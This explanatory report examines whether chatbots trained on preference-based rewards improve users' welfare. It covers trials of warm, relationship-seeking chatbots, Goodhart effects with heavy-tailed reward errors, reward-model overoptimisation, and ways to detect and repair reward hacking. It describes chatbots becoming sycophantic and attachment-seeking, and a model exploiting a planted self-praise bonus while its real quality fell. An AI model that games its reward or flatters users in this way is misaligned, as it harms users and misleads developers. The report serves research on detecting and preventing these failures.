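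In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warmer versions more helpful. Over the month as a whole, they were 6 points sadder when conversations with these versions ended, and this difference grew over time. Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was moderately warm by the same measure.

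Despite this attachment, the four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health. For comparison, the researchers ran a separate trial with 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once.

The result matters for reward models because they are trained mostly on first impressions. Developers who used ratings from the first conversation would overestimate how much people keep enjoying a friendly chatbot by a factor of nearly three, and would learn nothing about whether the chatbot is good for its users.

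### An app designed to improve well-being

The most positive results come from an app built to improve well-being. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, whose chatbot asks users how they feel and then suggests activities such as journaling, walking or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges and universities either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

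By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotions than the control group (by 0.33 standard deviations). Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging increased. Mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure of how well life is going, held steady among app users but declined in the control group. The app had no significant effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress.

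These benefits look large next to the results of the AI Security Institute's trial, but this trial used a weaker control. Students on the waiting list knew they were receiving nothing, and students with the app may have reported feeling better because they expected to. For the six main outcomes that improved, the tests of whether the two groups diverged over time gave *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so none of these results is strong evidence by itself.

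Two of the trial's six authors work for Flourish Science, the company behind the app, and sit on its board. A third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection at the colleges, reported no conflicts of interest.

Even if the benefits are real, the chatbot's replies may not have caused them. Someone who spends more time with friends because an app suggested it might have benefited as much from a weekly text message. A trial that gave the control group an ordinary chatbot, or the same activities without a chatbot, could separate these explanations.

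### Why these trials do not test a reward function

To compare reward functions directly, researchers would train copies of the same chatbot with different rewards, randomly assign users to the copies and measure the users' welfare weeks or months later. No such trial seems to have been published. The AI Security Institute used one model and varied the topic and the instructions, so its results can't show whether a model trained on a different reward would have helped people more. The steering trial came closest, but its researchers changed the model's personality directly instead of training it on a different reward.

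Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared models with different training. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model, one with a description of the participant in its instructions, one fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, and one also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fine-tuning used people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

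Participants preferred the two fine-tuned versions of the model to the other two, and adapting the model to each person added little. The fine-tuned versions were also more sycophantic, more relationship-seeking and wordier. But the study collected only immediate judgements, such as ratings and what people said they would pay for a subscription. Everyone tried all four versions in a session of about 52 minutes, so a later survey could not have linked a change in well-being to any one version.

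These studies give experimental support for each step of an argument that training on preferences harms users, but the conclusion also depends on how large the effects are. The steps are that the training makes chatbots more flattering and more relationship-seeking, that flattery makes people less willing to repair their relationships, and that relationship-seeking makes them more attached without making them better off. Training might make a chatbot only slightly more flattering, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that usually agreed with one that disapproved. The same training may also make a chatbot clearer and more useful, which could outweigh the harm.

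Developers could also try to build later outcomes into the reward. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should be optimised for well-being, proposes asking willing users how they are days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers would at first use the answers to evaluate chatbots, and would use them for training only after validating the measures.

That caution seems right, because a delayed rating can mislead too. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about 1 point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and the gap was the same for advice about hobbies. A chatbot trained on these ratings might learn to give advice that is easy to follow, such as going for a walk, even to someone who needs to have a difficult conversation with their boss.

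## How a valid measure can fail as an optimisation target

Even if researchers found that a delayed rating agreed well with other evidence of how people were doing, training a chatbot to raise that rating could still leave people no better off, or worse off. Raising an imperfect score often does some good, though, so the usual warning, Goodhart's law ("When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"), is too pessimistic if taken literally. How much good it does depends on the kind of error in the score and on how hard the developer optimises it.

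### Choosing the highest score

In the simplest model, an option's score *U* is its true benefit *V* plus an error *X*. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and benefit is then 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which most researchers would accept as good convergent validity.

A planner scores 100 options and picks the highest. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.5. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning option scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Its expected benefit is only about 1.8. An option usually wins because it is good and because the error happened to favour it, and here the two contribute equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of 0 is

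E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

The planner will be disappointed if she expected a benefit of 3.5, but she has not chosen badly. Picking at random would have given her an expected benefit of 0, and picking with an error-free score would have given her 2.5. The expected benefit of the highest-scoring option keeps rising as she searches through more options.

### When the error has a heavy tail

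The reassuring part of this result assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous values occasionally occur. Investment returns are a familiar example. A reward model could have heavy-tailed errors if a flaw in it gave huge scores to a few strange replies.

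Suppose the error has the density 2/(π(1 + *x*²)²), a rescaled version of Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its mean is still 0 and its standard deviation 1, so the score still correlates with benefit at 0.71. The table gives the approximate expected benefit of the option the planner picks.

| Options to choose from | Perfect score | Score with bell-curve error | Score with heavy-tailed error |
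| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed error, searching harder makes the result worse. Suppose an option scores 10, either from a benefit of 5 and an error of 5 or from a benefit of 0 and an error of 10. If benefit and error both follow bell curves, the even split is much more likely, because two fairly unusual values together are more probable than one extremely unusual value. With the heavy-tailed error, the option with no benefit is nearly 18,000 times as likely as the even split, so a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error.

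Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a measure's error is independent of benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected benefit of options scoring above a cut-off approaches the overall average as the cut-off rises. In the limit, the planner does no better than if she had picked at random. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and benefit has no upper limit, the expected benefit grows without limit.

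Whether the error is independent of the benefit matters as much as how heavy the error's tail is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is right on average at every level of benefit and its errors follow bell curves. The score is exact for options with a benefit above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre options in between, its error has a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go to mediocre options with large positive errors, and the expected benefit again falls to 0. A reward model could have this fault if it scored excellent and terrible replies accurately but ordinary ones erratically.

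Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the chatbot's probabilities for different replies move away from their original values. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail to help when rewards are heavy-tailed. A chatbot can produce an extremely high-scoring reply on rare occasions and behave normally otherwise, which gives it a high average reward with almost no drift.

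The two open reward models tested seemed to have light tails, at least on realistic text. This is encouraging, but the models were small, the tests could not search every possible reply, and a light-tailed reward does not prove that the error is independent of benefit.

### Moving the score without moving the benefit

The planner only has to choose among options that each already have a score and a benefit. Many organisations instead act on people to raise their scores. Such an action can raise a score without raising the benefit that usually goes with it, even if the score has no random error.

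The best-known case comes from cardiology. Extra heartbeats are a warning sign in people who have had a heart attack, and in the 1980s doctors hoped that suppressing them with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, researchers assigned 755 patients to the drugs encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months per patient, because those on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat and 2.5 times the risk of dying from any cause (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5).

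The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts, but they could also trigger fatal rhythms. A second trial tested another drug, ethmozine, and ended in 1992 after more patients died or had cardiac arrests on it than on placebo. A doctor who knew only that extra beats correlated with death would have concluded that all three drugs saved lives. Counting the beats more precisely would not have helped her, because the harm came from the drugs' other effects.

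Gao and colleagues describe a similar fault in chatbots. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. The chatbot then writes longer answers that contain no more information.

### Predicting long-term benefit from a short trial

Welfare can take years to respond to an action, so researchers would like to know when a short-term measure can stand in for it. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many short-term measures into a "surrogate index". Researchers use older data to learn how the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome. They then predict that outcome for everyone in a new trial and compare the averages for the treated and untreated groups.

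*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to work. Treatment must be random, or as good as random once researchers take people's background into account. The link between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the older data as in the trial, a condition called comparability. The most demanding condition is surrogacy. If *Y* is the long-term outcome, *S* the short-term outcomes and *B* a person's background, surrogacy implies that

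E[*Y* | *S*, *B*, treated] = E[*Y* | *S*, *B*, untreated].

Once we know how a patient was doing in the short term, also knowing whether she received the treatment should not improve our prediction of her future. This condition failed badly in CAST, where a patient whose extra heartbeats had stopped because of flecainide was in more danger than a similar patient who had few extra beats without the drug.

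Surrogacy is especially likely to fail when an action is new. Suppose that in older surveys, each extra hour a week that people spend with friends goes with 0.1 points more life satisfaction two years later. In a six-week trial, a chatbot that coaches people raises this time by two hours, so the index predicts a gain of 0.2 points. But the chatbot also makes some users less confident in their own decisions, which lowers average life satisfaction by 0.3 points over the two years, so the true effect is a loss of 0.1 points. Researchers could not have learnt about this harm from the older surveys, because nobody in them had used the chatbot.

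Researchers could add a measure of confidence to the index. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) says that surrogacy becomes more plausible as researchers include more short-term outcomes, but it also explains why that may not be enough. A trait such as sociability may raise both short-term and long-term outcomes, so the older data can still exaggerate how much an extra hour with friends helps.

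Online companies have more experience with this problem than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time.

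The short-term effect of a change sometimes reverses in the long term, and the experts thought this was more common in some areas, including content quality. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar posts for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube ranked trashy and tabloid-style videos lower, which reduced viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks but increased it after three months.

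These results are about activity and revenue, not welfare. Activity next week predicts activity next year partly because it is the same quantity measured earlier. A click is less directly connected to whether someone's life is going well, so there is less reason to expect a short-term effect on clicks to have the same sign as the long-term effect on welfare. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

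### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully what happens as a developer optimises harder against a reward model. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies, through reinforcement learning or by picking the reply the proxy scored highest out of many.

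In both cases, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the gold score when choosing the best of *n* replies followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 replies. If the developer chooses the best of 60,000, the gold score drops to about 0.66. The researchers proposed this curve using data for up to 1,000 replies, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

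The fall matters because independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused it. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the optimised replies became unlike those the proxies were trained on. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall. In their experiments, a penalty on KL divergence acted much like stopping training early and didn't raise the best achievable score.

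Later researchers found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the pattern and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly with

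√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation brings no more real benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Collecting more comparisons allows more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Taken literally, doubling the largest possible gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion, because log *M* has to quadruple.

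The formula was tested with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters. It fitted very well, but for the smallest proxy a simple logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns.

Both teams measured benefit with another reward model. Their results therefore show how a proxy can diverge from the judgements it learned, but not how those judgements can become a poor measure of welfare.

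### Why a small average error is not enough

Making the reward model accurate before using it prevents over-optimisation only if it is accurate about the replies that the optimised chatbot will give. These replies may be very rare in the training data.

Suppose one reply in a million contains a certain trick, and the reward model overrates such replies by 100 points. These replies add only 0.0001 points to the model's average error, and a test on 10,000 held-out replies has a 99% chance of including none of them. But a chatbot that learns the trick can use it in every reply.

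A small enough average error would rule this out if every option appeared often enough in the data. Suppose the reward model's errors on the data have average size *ε*, and each option the chatbot could choose makes up at least a share *p* of the data. If the chatbot picks the option with the highest score, its choice is worse than the best option by at most *ε*/*p*. The choice can be worse only if the reward model overrates it, underrates the best option, or both, and the shortfall is no larger than the two errors combined. Those errors cannot total more than *ε*/*p* without pushing the average above *ε*.

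With a fixed set of data that covers every option, a small enough error therefore guarantees a good choice. But for any fixed error above zero, some datasets contain an option so rarely that the guarantee is useless. If *p* is one in a million, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point requires an average error below a millionth of a point. Lukas Fluri and colleagues prove results of this kind for reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), and show that keeping the trained system close to its original behaviour does not remove the problem in general.

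### Detecting and repairing a bad reward

Developers can't find every flaw in advance, so some researchers try to detect reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, while the system is still training. Such methods are hard to test on real training runs because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this by planting the flaw themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on scores from a judge model, plus a secret bonus for a particular habit, such as praising its own answer.

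The model learned to exploit a reward bonus in six of eight settings. On a test of health advice, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The developer would have seen only a rising reward. Habits that tended to accompany good answers early in training took over fastest, presumably because the model was already learning to produce them.

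Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches the training logs for such habits without seeing the bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 training steps on average, although it was 82 steps late in one run. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs. But each run had only one planted flaw. The comparison also covered only runs where hacking occurred, so it did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

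A developer who finds a flaw in a reward function can try to correct it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a system on a faulty reward function written by a person. They then collect comparisons between the system's behaviour and that of a safer system, and use them to learn a correction, which mostly lowers the reward for overrated behaviour. They repeat the cycle with the corrected reward.

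One of their four simulations concerned insulin for people with diabetes. The original reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment, so the trained system saved money at the expense of patients' health. After the repair, the system did better than the safer system, as it did in the other three simulations, but training for longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the results worse again. The method needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, probably because it collected them where optimisation had already exposed a fault. However, a computer generated the comparisons from the true reward, which no human rater knows.

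The other common remedies also have drawbacks. Stopping training early works well if the developer knows where benefit peaks, but finding the peak requires a separate measure of benefit. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it also removes the incentive to produce an unusually large real benefit. Collecting fresh human judgements during training keeps the reward model up to date with the chatbot's new replies but doesn't address faults that raters can't see.

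### A validation procedure

The two kinds of error in the planner's problem gave the same correlation with benefit but very different results, so anyone validating an optimisation target needs evidence of what happens when it is optimised. For example, a company that wants to train a chatbot with a model of users' later life satisfaction would need this evidence.

The company should first state which account of welfare it is using, because that determines what it needs to measure. It should also decide in advance whose welfare counts, how long to wait before measuring it and what result would count as failure. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose answers that favour whichever measure improved.

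The company should test the model's predictions on new people and later periods. A random split of one survey leaves the same events and habits in both halves, so the company should also hold out entire years, regions or types of user. It should examine the highest-scoring cases closely, because training will produce more of them. In the planner's problem, options that score about 5 have an average benefit of 2.5 with bell-curve error but only 1.0 with heavy-tailed error. A sample of very high-scoring cases would reveal this difference, which the overall correlation does not show.

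Good predictions would justify a trial that randomly assigns people to chatbots trained on the same reward to different strengths. One group should get the chatbot from before this training. Comparing that chatbot with only one trained version could mislead. If welfare rises by 0.05 standard deviations under light training and falls by 0.05 under heavy training, the reward would look safe in a trial of the light version and useless in a trial of the heavy one. Testing several strengths lets the company see whether welfare stops rising while the reward continues to climb. The feed-ranking trial on Facebook, X and Reddit compared different rankings, but not different strengths of the same one.

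The trial's welfare measures must be independent of the training. If the reward predicts life satisfaction from what users type, the company could use randomly timed questions about mood, reports from friends, or records of sleep and work. A second questionnaire is weaker evidence because the chatbot may have changed how people answer questionnaires in general.

An average can also hide harm to a minority, as the hospital risk score hid the greater needs of Black patients. The company should choose a few subgroups in advance to analyse separately, including people who were unhappy at the start and those who use the chatbot most. It should identify heavy users by their behaviour before the trial, since the chatbot itself may affect how much people use it. Where one person's use affects others, as with social media, the company should randomise whole groups of friends.

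The measure needs a new check whenever the users change or the chatbot is retrained, because retraining may lead the chatbot to exploit a different flaw in the measure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that after CAST, doctors wrongly applied the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. A favourable result from one group of users can be wrongly applied to another in the same way.

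### How many people the trial needs

Small effects on welfare require very large trials. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* standard deviations between two groups of equal size, using the usual 5% significance level. They need about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

people in each group. For *δ* = 0.05, this gives 15.7/0.0025 ≈ 6,300. The table shows how the number changes with the design.

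| What the researchers want to detect | People per group |
| --- | --- |
| Difference of 0.2 standard deviations | 390 |
| Difference of 0.1 | 1,600 |
| Difference of 0.05 | 6,300 |
| Difference of 0.05, adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.7 with later ones | 3,200 |
| Difference of 0.05, randomising groups of 50 friends whose answers correlate at 0.02 | 12,400 |
| Difference of 0.05 between the effects on two equal halves of the users | 25,100 |

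Adjusting for starting scores multiplies the required sample size by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between scores at the start and the end. In the AI Security Institute's trial, this correlation was at least 0.89 over two to three weeks, which would reduce 6,300 to about 1,300. The correlation would probably be lower over a year, so the adjustment would reduce the sample size less in a longer trial.

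A difference of 0.05 standard deviations, close to the effect of leaving Facebook, is worth looking for. A chatbot with 100 million users could do a great deal of good or harm that a trial of a few hundred people might not detect.

Testing four strengths of training would require about 25,000 people to complete the final survey. If only 40% complete it, as in the feed-ranking trial, the company would have to recruit 63,000. That is expensive for a university but not for a large platform. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that at least seven platforms have run experiments lasting three months or more. Health services would find the procedure harder to carry out, because they use one value set for everyone and can't easily give neighbouring patients different ones.

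Even a trial this large gives a score with some error. Suppose a company runs 20 such trials, each comparing a different chatbot with its own control group of 6,300, and the chatbots' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The chatbot with the highest score will appear about 0.05 standard deviations better than the average chatbot, but by the planner's formula its true advantage will be only about 0.03. If the company releases that chatbot, it should run a new trial to measure the chatbot's benefit.
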